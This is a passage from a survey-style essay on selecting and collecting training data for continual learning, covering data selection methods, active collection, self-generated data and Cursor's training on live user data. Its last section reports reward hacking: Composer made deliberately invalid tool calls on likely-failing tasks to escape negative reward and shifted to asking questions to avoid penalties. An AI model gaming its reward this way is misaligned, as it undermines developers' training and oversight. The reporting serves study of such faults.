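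Zhao and colleagues give experimental evidence rather than a derivation. When they removed the anchor term, TinyLlama's forgetting rose from 0.4 to 5.0 points. When they removed the frontier term, forgetting was only 0.5 points, but the medical gain fell from 5.5 to 0.8. Forgetting was 0.6 points when they chose documents only by the length of the anchor gradient, and 4.0 points when they used only the length of the frontier gradient. In this experiment, documents with long anchor gradients protected old skills, which is the opposite of what the quadratic formula suggests.

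One possible explanation is that these documents act like replay: medical text that relies on the same weights as general text may keep exercising the old skills. Zhao and colleagues also observed that ordinary training lowers the Fisher information of the sensitive weights, while training on their selected documents mostly preserves it, which would fit this explanation. A more direct test would be to check whether the gradients of the selected documents agree with those of general text. Until someone does this, the results on medical text support the anchor term better than the argument for it does.

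### Choosing examples that preserve old skills

A developer can also leave the new data as it is and select the examples that protect the old abilities. In *NADS* (Zhang, Wu and Du, 2026), these come from a pool of synthetic examples, because the model's original training data is unavailable. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, called the navigator, on the new task with no protection against forgetting.
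2. Score each synthetic example by the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the navigator's, giving less weight to words about which the original model was uncertain.
3. Choose a set with high scores and varied content, using another log-determinant to reward variety.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the new task, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the chosen examples.

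The navigator shows which abilities this training would damage. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights to program. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its programming score from 28.2% to 45.1% and lowered its average on four general tests from 43.0% to 37.5%. With NADS, the model scored 44.4% on programming and 42.5% on the general tests.

With the same penalty and the same number of randomly chosen examples, the general average was 38.0%, hardly better than with no protection. This suggests that choosing the right examples matters a lot. But Marek and colleagues prevented most forgetting with a similar penalty on unselected text, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The strength of the penalty or the type of text may explain the difference. NADS also requires fine-tuning the model twice.

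### Learning from part of each image task

*Continual Learning on a Data Diet* (Gok Yildirim, Yildirim and Vanschoren, 2024) tested whether continual learners do better when they train on only part of each new task. For each task, the learner spent the first 10% of its training on all the pictures, then selected a subset and trained on that for the rest. The best selection method overall was GraphCut, which looks for pictures that cover the dataset without repeating each other. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks.

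| Learner | All pictures | Random 10% | 10% chosen by GraphCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER, which replays stored pictures | 58.5% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DER, which adds a network for each task | 56.9% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| FOSTER, which adds features and then compresses them | 54.8% | 52.4% | 50.9% |
| LwF, which limits changes in outputs and stores nothing | 51.2% | 31.6% | 25.3% |

Selection helped ER and DER by reducing forgetting. The gain for ER is uncertain, since its accuracy with all the pictures varied by more than 6 points between runs. On CIFAR-100, which has half as many pictures per task, keeping only the 10% that GraphCut selected lowered ER's accuracy from 39.5% to 33.0%. Larger subsets sometimes helped slightly.

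LwF did badly with every selection method. Even when the methods kept 90% of the pictures, it scored about 31%, compared with 51.8% for a random 90%. Leaving out a tenth of the pictures is unlikely to cause so large a loss. The brief training before selection may be responsible, because random selection doesn't need that training and it lacks LwF's protection against forgetting.

The experiments also used DeepCore, a public code library. Liu and Han found nine errors in it (*Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, 2026). One error reversed a sign in a method called Herding and lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.9 points when it kept a tenth of the images. Herding was the worst method for ER at that size, so its ranking there needs rechecking.

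### Random selection as a baseline

Many selection methods that work on small pools do worse than random choice on large ones. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million. The table gives average scores for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
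|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool contains more good examples, but also more strange ones that a flawed score may rank highly. Only two methods improved with the larger pool. RDS+ compares the model's own internal representations of the examples, while the other method uses representations from a separate model, GTR. The GTR method's average rose from 42.1 to 46.4. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), an earlier study of fine-tuning, used two datasets with millions of examples to test methods that don't rely on an outside model. Almost none was significantly better than random choice.

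These scores leave out the computing used for selection. If selection uses 20 units from a budget of 100, random choice leaves those 20 units for more training. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings together several studies that include this computing. In experiments by Yin and Rush, perplexity was worth the computing it used only if the model being trained was about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and gradient methods only if it was about 10 times as large. RDS+ made up for the computing it used once the selected set reached about 326,000 examples.

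Liu and Han compared ways of choosing training images at eight compute budgets on each of two datasets, counting selection time toward the budget and using each method's best tested settings. One of three simple strategies won each of the 16 comparisons: random choice balanced across classes, a new random sample in each pass, or all the data for fewer passes. On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU-hours, training on all the data reached 66.2% accuracy, balanced random choice 65.8%, and Herding 64.1%. Herding used 5.5 of those hours for selection. Choosing a smaller subset would not have saved much time, because processing the full dataset takes 95% to 99% of selection time.

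With enough computing, it may be better not to filter web text at all. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models from scratch on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions. Filtered text produced better models when computing was limited, but models with at least 330 million weights did best on the unfiltered text after many passes over it. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would become the best choice at about $10^{30}$ operations. Most updates have far less computing relative to the available text, so filters may still help them, but the result suggests that filters should be looser when more computing is available. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found this pattern, and predicts that at $10^{23}$ operations the best filter keeps the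 top 10% of one web collection and the top 30% of another.

Some selection methods beat random choice. In *InstructDiff* (2026), a model trained on 10,000 selected mathematics examples scored 29.8, compared with 27.9 for 10,000 random ones and 27.2 for all 100,000. Luo and colleagues report that MATES, a method that reselects text as pre-training proceeds, matched random choice with 43% of the computing, including the computing used for selection.

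Fisher-guided selection also seems to beat random choice when both get the same compute. At 4 billion tokens, selection took 76.5 GPU-hours and training took 107.5. Without the selection step, that time would have allowed training on about 2.8 billion more randomly chosen tokens. To catch up, the model would have needed to gain more than 5 points on the medical tests from those extra tokens, when the first 4 billion had added 0.2. But the evidence comes from one domain and two models, and many other methods lost their advantage when researchers tried them on larger pools.

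### What the scores take for granted

Every score in this section depends on a target that a person chose. For RDS+, the user supplies tens to hundreds of examples of the desired task. The quality classifiers that Nait Saada and colleagues tested gave the best results on ARC-Easy when ARC-Easy was the reference set. The 92.4% chemistry share follows from the decision to accept a 3% rise in general loss. Even a random sample reflects the proportions of the pool. Two collections made up most of the 5.8 million examples that Ivison and colleagues used, so they also tested a version balanced across sources.

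Continual pre-training can damage abilities that are left out when choosing what to protect. Zhao and colleagues estimated Fisher information from English text, so a weight that matters only for German would look insensitive, and the frontier term would favour documents that change it. They also chose medicine as the domain before the selector scored any documents. The same procedure could be run on legal documents, but its scores would not show which field the model's users needed.

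## Deciding what new data to collect

No selection method can add data missing from the pool, so active collection has to come first. Jiang and colleagues argue that most machine learning research skips this step.

Reinforcement learners explore, but usually inside a simulator, and Jiang and colleagues argue that a simulator plays the same role as a dataset. It can produce only the situations that its designer made possible. Seeking out unusual situations there changes how often the learner meets each one, but adds no new ones. If the virtual assistant practises on simulated shops that all have a shopping basket, exploring will never lead it to a shop that takes orders by chat. Researchers working on either datasets or simulators therefore treat data collection as a solved problem.

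At present, people make most decisions about what data to collect. If an AI assistant answers questions about song lyrics badly, its developers might write a web crawler to gather lyrics. Jiang and colleagues consider this approach costly and prone to the developers' biases. Developers can instead record the assistant's own interactions, but training on them can reinforce its existing behavior.

### A criterion for new data

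Jiang and colleagues give three conditions for a training task to have high learning potential:

- **Improvability:** the model does not yet fully succeed at the task.
- **Learnability:** the model can learn efficiently to do better.
- **Consistency:** the right behaviour in this task does not conflict with the right behaviour in others.

A shop that the assistant already handles perfectly fails the first condition. A shop with pages in a language it can't read fails the second. A simulated shop where the "cancel" button places the order fails the third. Whether a shop meets the first two conditions depends on the current model, so a shop worth studying this month can be useless next month.

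High learning potential is not enough, since a model could learn a great deal that nobody needs. The full criterion adds two distances:

$$\text{score}(m) = C(m, \pi) + \alpha \sum_i \Delta_D(m, m_i) - \sum_k \beta_k\, \Delta_G(m, m_k).$$

Here $m$ is a candidate task or source of data, and $C$ is its learning potential for the current model $\pi$. The $m_i$ are the best candidates found so far, and the $m_k$ are examples of tasks people care about. $\Delta_D$ and $\Delta_G$ measure distance, and $\alpha$ and the $\beta_k$ are weights. The $\Delta_D$ term rewards variety, and the $\Delta_G$ term, called grounding, penalises candidates far from the example tasks.

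The table applies the criterion to three things the assistant's developers could collect. The numbers are invented, and all the weights are equal.

| Candidate | Learning potential | Distance from data already found | Distance from useful tasks | Score | Score without grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pages from a familiar shop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pages from an unfamiliar shop | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
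| Pages of gibberish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The unfamiliar shop has the highest score. Without the grounding term, gibberish would score highest, because it resembles nothing in the collection and the model predicts it badly.

The gibberish appears to have high learning potential because of a measurement error. Learning potential is the improvement that training would bring, but a developer may estimate it from the model's current errors, some of which training can't remove. The best possible prediction for a fair coin is a 50% chance of heads, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on every toss. A model that already predicts 50% has nothing to learn from more tosses, but a developer who collects data with high loss would keep recording them. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating this irreducible noise and subtracting it, or averaging over many attempts. CSReL, the method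 for choosing replay examples, subtracts the noise using a model trained on the whole dataset, which is impossible when the data hasn't been collected yet.

Grounding would still be necessary even with a perfect measure of learning potential. For example, an invented language with strict grammar could be new to a model, and the model could learn it and improve at it, but this would not help people who want to buy shoes.

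Forgetting also affects what a learner should collect. Jiang and colleagues treat forgetting as a separate problem, but note that a learner must keep its solutions to old challenges to find new ones. If the assistant forgot how to use a familiar shop, the shop's learning potential would rise again, and the criterion could lead the developers to collect pages they already have.

Jiang and colleagues "do not offer a specific solution" for pursuing the criterion. They leave open how the weights should change over time and how to compare the value of data from people, crawlers and the model's own use. They also do not know how strong the grounding should be. Strong grounding keeps out gibberish but can exclude unfamiliar material that would help indirectly.

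### Searching the web for pictures

Li, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Internet Explorer*, built a learner that searches for its own training pictures. A person supplies a small collection of unlabelled target pictures, such as photographs of cats and dogs. The learner then repeats these steps:

1. Choose search terms from a list of 146,347 concepts, and let a language model add a descriptor, such as "baby" for "duck".
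2. Download the first 100 Google image results for each search.
3. Score each picture by its average similarity to the 15 target pictures most like it, using the network's own features.
4. Train the network, without labels, on the target pictures and the downloaded ones.
5. Keep the better-scoring half of the new pictures for later rounds.
6. Update the estimated value of every search term.

The learner can't try every term, so in step 6 it assumes that terms with similar meanings have similar value. If "golden retriever" worked, "labrador retriever" probably will too. It gives a bonus to terms with uncertain estimates. The best 250 terms then get 80% of the searches, and the rest of the list gets the other 20%.

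Li and colleagues calculate how many searches this can save. Suppose that $n$ terms include $c$ groups of $s$ useful terms each. Random searching takes $nH_{cs}$ searches on average to find all the useful terms, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$. If finding one term reveals its whole group, the average falls to $nH_c/s$. For two groups of 100 terms, that is about 2,200 searches instead of 860,000. Real groups don't fit this assumption exactly, but in the run on cats and dogs, the estimates for all dog terms rose soon after the first search for a dog.

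The table shows how accurately a simple classifier could label the target pictures from the network's features. CLIP is a larger network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

| Target pictures | Before searching | Random terms | Learned terms | Learned terms with descriptors | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39.9% | 39.6% | 43.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% |
| Food | 78.3% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
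| Cats and dogs | 85.3% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Everyday objects | 58.0% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 80.1% | 86.7% |

Learning which terms to search for added 1 to 4 points on the first three collections, but did slightly worse than random terms on everyday objects. The descriptors often helped more, probably by making the pictures of each thing more varied. On satellite images, random terms did as well as the complete method.

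The noise problem also appeared when Li and colleagues scored food pictures by the network's training loss, and the learner tended to choose noisy, irrelevant ones. Final accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 84.6% when they scored pictures by similarity to 15 target pictures. Splitting searches evenly between the names of the foods and random related terms also gave 81.2%, so using the loss was no better than a much simpler strategy. Scoring by similarity to just one target picture gave 83.2%. That rule rewarded pictures of zebras and books because they resembled a few odd pictures in the food collection.

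Collecting data that is too similar to the target can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues also collected the pictures most similar to each target picture from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images. For cats and dogs, accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 87.0% when the learner used text searches on the same collection. They suspect that near-copies of the target pictures contained too little new information.

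In this system, a person sets the goal by supplying target pictures, and similarity to those pictures is the only check on what the learner downloads. A developer who knows what is new but has no pictures of it needs another starting point.

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *From Categories to Classifiers*, gave a continual learner only the names of new categories. At each step, it searched four websites for pictures matching those names. Ambiguous names got an extra word, such as "snapdragon flower", because "snapdragon" alone could return computer chips. The learner then trained a classifier on the new pictures and all those it had downloaded earlier. On Split CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 38.7% with web pictures and 43.2% with the dataset's own labelled pictures. On CLEAR10, a set of photographs from successive periods, average accuracy was 65.3% with web pictures and 70.0%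 with the labelled ones. Each sequence took about half an hour or less and cost under $15, whereas labelling the 30,000 pictures in CLEAR10 had cost $4,500.

Having many web pictures partly makes up for their low quality. In a separate test on types of aircraft, a classifier trained on web pictures scored 57.5%, while one trained on a far smaller labelled set scored 38.5%. Training on only the first ten results from each website gave 18.3%. Removing the roughly 30% of pictures that were duplicates or likely errors made no difference.

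This learner cannot check whether it has found the right kind of picture. Its searches for "bus" returned pictures of the outsides of buses, but most bus pictures in CLEAR10 show the inside, so it did badly on the whole category. A person also has to give it the category names. Prabhu and colleagues also tested it on products that became popular between 2000 and 2020, such as the PlayStation 2 and face masks. It could find pictures of face masks within minutes, but it could not detect that people had started wearing them, so the researchers had to supply the name.

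### Agents that look for datasets

Language model agents can search for whole datasets and use test results to decide what to look for next. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve small language models in mathematics, programming, finance, medicine and science. In each of five rounds, an agent searched Hugging Face, a public website for datasets and models, and selected examples. It then trained the model on up to 40,000 of them, read the model's answers to practice tests and revised its written principles for choosing data. The researchers set the goals and checked the results on tests the agents never saw.

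The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, raised scores on these tests by 2.3 points, averaged across three models and five subjects. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model lowered them by 0.3. These figures are for the round with the best practice scores, which was the last round for only two of the nine pairs of agent and model. The largest gain was in medicine, where one model went from 23.7% to 38.5%. That model had often failed to end its answers with the letter of an option, so part of its gain came from learning the test's format. Scores in mathematics usually fell.

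The agents' choices also hardly depended on which model they were trying to improve. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs as the number of datasets both used divided by the number either used. Two runs of the same agent had an overlap of 0.24, and runs of different agents 0.07. For the same agent, the overlap was 0.23 when both runs trained the same model and 0.25 when they trained different ones. But learning potential depends on the model, so an agent that estimated it well should choose different data for a model weak in medicine than for one weak in programming. The agents also added fewer new datasets in each round.

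The comparison is with the models before this training, so it doesn't show how much randomly chosen datasets would have helped. The software around an agent also matters. The average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points in single runs of three different programs that used the same DeepSeek model to make decisions. The models behind the two leading agents came out in July 2026, so newer models may search better.

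There is some evidence that larger models are better at judging what data they need. Cho and colleagues let models choose two of four old tasks to replay, after reading about the new task. The model with 4 billion weights later kept 95.7% of its previously correct answers on other tests, compared with 92.9% when the choice was random. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights gained nothing from choosing.

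*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ALAS, a system that gathers current facts instead of using existing datasets. It writes a curriculum for a field its user chooses, retrieves web pages, turns them into questions and answers, and trains the model on these. It then revises the curriculum based on test results. The data it collects is more suitable for updating an outdated model than old training sets are.

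### Choosing where to put the camera

A factory can change the data it collects by moving a camera or a lamp. Chavan, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Active Data Collection and Management for Real-World Continual Learning via Pretrained Oracle*, compare such arrangements using an "oracle", a network trained on general photographs. The oracle turns each picture into a list of numbers. It does not change as the factory's own model learns, so the factory model's forgetting can't distort the comparison.

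To choose a camera for finding defects, an operator first photographs the same good and defective parts from every position. For camera $c$, the method calculates

$$S_c = \lVert \mu_G - \mu_A \rVert - \alpha\,(D_G + D_A),$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_A$ are the average lists for good and defective parts, $D_G$ and $D_A$ measure how widely each group spreads around its average, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The camera with the highest value wins. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and the averages are 6 apart for one camera, with spreads of 2 and 3, and 5 apart for another, with spreads of 1 and 1. The values are 1 and 3, so the operator should use the second camera, although its averages are closer together.

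In a laboratory test with seven cameras and 16 metal plates, half of them scratched, the method chose the third camera. Chavan and colleagues support the choice with plots of the pictures' positions but do not compare defect detectors trained on each camera's pictures.

They do report accuracy for recognising industrial parts. Using the oracle and notes on how the pictures were taken, they picked three camera positions and kept 11,088 of 38,000 pictures. A network trained on these reached 77.5%, compared with 43.4% for a random set of the same size and 89.4% for all the pictures. For a collection of metal objects, where they kept about 9% of the pictures, accuracy was 68.9% with the chosen pictures, 52.1% with a random set and 94.2% with all the pictures.

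The first gap is surprisingly large, because a random set of that size should include every camera position. Human knowledge of the set-up may explain part of it. When the oracle chose 20 pictures of each part without that knowledge, accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 35.1% for random choice. These experiments selected from existing pictures, so they only simulate the decision of what to photograph. The operator sets the goal and can mark bad pictures, and the oracle checks for near-copies and outliers. A rare defect also looks like an outlier, so a factory would need a person to review the pictures the method removes.

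### Designing training environments

In a simulator, a program can create a new situation by changing a few settings, such as the position of walls in a maze. The simplest approach is to choose the settings at random. Jiang and colleagues report that learners become more robust when the program adapts the settings to what the learners can already do.

One way to adapt them is called unsupervised environment design. A teacher program proposes settings, and a student learns to act in the resulting environment. The teacher's reward can be the student's regret, the difference between the best possible result and the student's own:

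$$\text{regret} = R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{student}}.$$

Suppose a student trains in three simulated shops, where a correct purchase earns 1 point. In the first, the student almost always succeeds and averages 0.95, so its regret is 0.05. In the second, success is possible but the student averages 0.3, so its regret is 0.7. The third has no buy button, so even a perfect student would score 0 and the regret is 0. A teacher that looked for low scores would choose the third shop, but one that maximises regret chooses the second. If neither the teacher nor the student can do better by changing its strategy alone, the student's strategy is the one that minimises its worst-case regret.

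Choosing tasks by regret excludes impossible tasks, but not possible ones that are still far too hard to learn from. The teacher also needs to estimate the best possible result, which is usually unknown for a new environment.

The simulator's designer sets the goal through the rewards and the adjustable settings, and the simulator's rules check each attempt. Jiang and colleagues expect learning to level off once the student has mastered the environments the settings can produce. They propose that a generative model could write new environments as programs. Their criterion includes grounding because most programs the model wrote without guidance would not run or would be irrelevant to useful tasks.

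### Models that write their own training data

A language model can also produce training text. In SEAL, a method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a model learns to write notes for its own updates:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several versions of a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. For each version, a copy of the model trains on it using a low-rank adapter.
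3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains to write more self-edits like the one whose copy scored best.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
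| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on a passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could recall. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same when they trained on plain articles about disasters. After two rounds of SEAL, the model learned slightly more from its own notes, called self-edits, than from notes written by a much larger model. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the model has to be trained on it and then tested. When Zweiger and colleagues applied many self-edits in sequence, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages.

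SEAL changes the form of the data, but a person supplies each passage and the questions that check whether the notes worked. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data, but both this study and SEAL let the model write only training examples and training settings.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model without human-written tasks. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then practises on three kinds of problem: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and reconstructing the program from examples. If the program reverses words and the input is "shop", the computer returns "pohs", and the model can check its prediction against that. The system rejects programs that fail to run, are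 unsafe or give different results each time, but running the code can't show whether a problem is worth solving. The researchers still set the general goal by choosing programming as the subject.

Later systems extend this idea to problems that no program can check. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes problems and another tries to solve them. The first copy's reward depends on how consistent the second copy's answers are, and is meant to favour problems at the edge of the second copy's ability. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) argues that nothing outside the model confirms that a problem is difficult. An ambiguous question could also produce inconsistent answers, so this reward can be high because of noise rather than learning potential, as the training loss was for food pictures.

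These systems tend to stop improving early. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), most of them reward problems based only on how often the solver gets them right, and the quality of the problems declines during training. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) mentions a study that likewise attributes the plateau to problem writers exploiting their reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research that identifies two safeguards: controlling what enters the training set and tying rewards to something outside the model. If either fails, collapse usually follows.

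One solution is to bring in outside material. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model that writes the problems uses a search engine, so its questions draw on real documents. With 3 billion weights, the resulting search agent matched one trained on human-written questions and answers, and did better on several tests. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that such systems should seek outside information suited to their present abilities. This is close to Jiang and colleagues' proposal, although this paper started from models meant to need no outside data.

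### Does collection have to be deliberate?

The comparison with CLIP gives some support to the view that broad data makes deliberate collection a minor matter. CLIP did better than Internet Explorer on birds, food and everyday objects, although nobody had gathered its pictures for those tests. Internet Explorer used far less computing for any one task. Li and colleagues report that CLIP took 4,000 GPU-hours to train, while Internet Explorer needed 72 for general training and about 52 more for each new task. The totals become equal at about 75 tasks, so a company whose model serves thousands of purposes has good reason to collect broadly. Mohri and colleagues' finding that unfiltered web text works best with enough computing also supports collecting broadly.

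Others expect synthetic data to become the main source of training data. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that leading language models will have trained on all public human-written text by 2028. They argue that progress will then depend on a model's ability to generate its own useful training data. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* notes that, in principle, nothing limits how much a model can learn from problems it sets itself.

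Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" in an October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They base this on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Any model of the world is therefore an approximation and has to be updated continuously.

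The hypothesis is a strong argument against relying on a fixed collection, however broad. CLIP's 400 million pictures can't include a product released after they were collected, and a language model with no data on a shop that opened last month can only produce guesses about its prices. Having the model write more text about the shop would only produce more guesses. Synthetic problems work better in programming, because running the code gives the model answers it did not already have, but no program can calculate who will win an election.

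But synthetic data can be useful. SEAL's notes helped a model absorb facts it could not learn from the original passage, though the facts themselves came from outside the model. Jiang and colleagues also recommend synthetic data if it stays close to real examples, for instance to give a self-driving car more practice in rare weather. The evidence so far suggests that a model can generate useful variations and exercises once it has the relevant facts, but needs an outside source for new facts.

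A collection criterion may not be the best way to keep up with a large and changing world. A broad monthly crawl might pick up the new shop without anyone looking for it. Deliberate collection has the clearest advantage when the missing data is rare, expensive or absent from the public web, like pictures of a scratched metal plate. Sutton and Javed propose a third approach, in which agents learn continuously from their own experience, though such an agent would learn about the new shop only if it went there.

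## Learning from data that the model's own use produces

An assistant that learned continuously from its own experience, as Sutton and Javed propose, would have a cheap and relevant source of data, because its users supply new examples from their real tasks every day. Most companies nevertheless don't train on this data until the next release. The few products that retrain on live use show how well this can work, but they also show its main weakness. The model's behavior helps determine the data it will learn from next.

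### Fixed weights and changing notes

Leading language models don't learn from conversations as they happen. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers may collect feedback, train a new version on it, test that version and release it, but the weights stay fixed while people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why changing the weights after every piece of feedback would be risky. Hostile users could easily make a model racist, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Both accounts are from early 2026, but Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still describes training and testing as finished before release.

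*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three places where a deployed system can keep what it learns. The first is the context window, which holds the current session and is then cleared. The second is an external store, such as a folder of notes, which lasts from one session to the next. An assistant that remembers a user's name has usually looked it up in such a store. The third is the weights, but changing them after release was still mainly a research topic when the paper was written in May 2026.

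Unlike weight updates, notes can't cause catastrophic forgetting, because they leave the weights unchanged. People can also read notes and delete the bad ones, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights.

The essay *When Memories Get Good* argues that notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that it will always see and longer documentation that it can open when needed. Suppose the context window holds 1 million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories each time, the other half fills up in 500,000/10,000 = 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits and compresses the notes. With only 1,000 new tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

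Deciding what to write down is the hard part, because the model has to identify information it has that a fresh copy of itself would lack, and predict how that copy will respond to the note. The essay suggests training for this directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, and a new copy would then use them on the same task, on similar tasks and on unrelated ones. The reward would be the combined performance minus a penalty for length. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. Current memory systems are known to have trouble with this, and they sometimes made agents worse in the AGENTCL tests. The essay doesn't report any trial of the proposal.

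Keeping notes is a way of choosing data. If the virtual assistant discovers that a shop has moved its returns page but doesn't write this down, it won't have that information in the next session, however large its memory is.

### The prediction for 2026

Around the start of 2026, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" that year. The publication Transformer reported his prediction alongside the doubts of Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject. Liu was commenting on Nested Learning, a Google design in which some layers of a network change quickly and others slowly. He thought the design probably made models forget a little less but still relied on people to supply neatly packaged data. He said a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem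 it was trying to solve. Jiang and colleagues made nearly the same objection in 2022.

With less than a month of the year left, the prediction has not come true for weight updates, at least on public evidence. Developers still release the leading general models as separate versions. Google's test model for Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, and its developers did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. In May, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) described a growing sense that continual learning is among the areas where AI lags furthest behind people.

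Learning from notes and long contexts has come further, as shown by gains on Continual Learning Bench and in Epoch AI's board game test. However, Asawa and colleagues found that agents often fitted their behaviour too closely to the latest observation. Someone who only wants an assistant that gets better with practice could reasonably call this partial success. But one user's assistant doesn't gain from another's experience unless the two share notes, and the board game test is a limited case because all the relevant experience arises within the game's rules.

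### Retraining on what users do

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained two models on data from their live use. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. On each request, the programmer can accept or reject a suggestion, or Tab can decide not to make one.

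A simplified version of the reward shows how Cursor turned this into training. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to ignore.

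Cursor uses on-policy data because its training method's gradient calculation is only valid for the model that produced the suggestions. After every update, Cursor therefore has to give the new model to users before it can take the next training step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. On-policy data also tended to cause less forgetting in the experiments described earlier.

The other model, Composer, writes and edits code over several steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that took about five hours as of March 2026:

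1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Update all the weights.
4. Run the new version on a set of tests to look for significant losses.
5. Release it if the results are good, and start again.

In a live comparison, edits by the updated model were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both gains are modest, but they were measured with real programmers, whom simulators imitate badly.

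Cursor uses data from live use to supplement other training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built a later version, Composer 2.5, by taking another company's open model, training it further on a large collection of code, and then applying reinforcement learning in a simulated setup. By November 2026, Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok among its models, so the five-hour cycle may no longer describe Cursor's current practice.

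### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

User behaviour is only an indirect sign of whether a model did well, so a model trained on it can learn to score well without doing well. Cursor at first discarded any example in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

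A subtler fault arose because part of the reward came from the quality of the code that Composer changed, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky change. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never made it worse than editing, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring that share. Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to catch in live training than in simulated training because users with work to do will complain, but this applies only to faults that users dislike.

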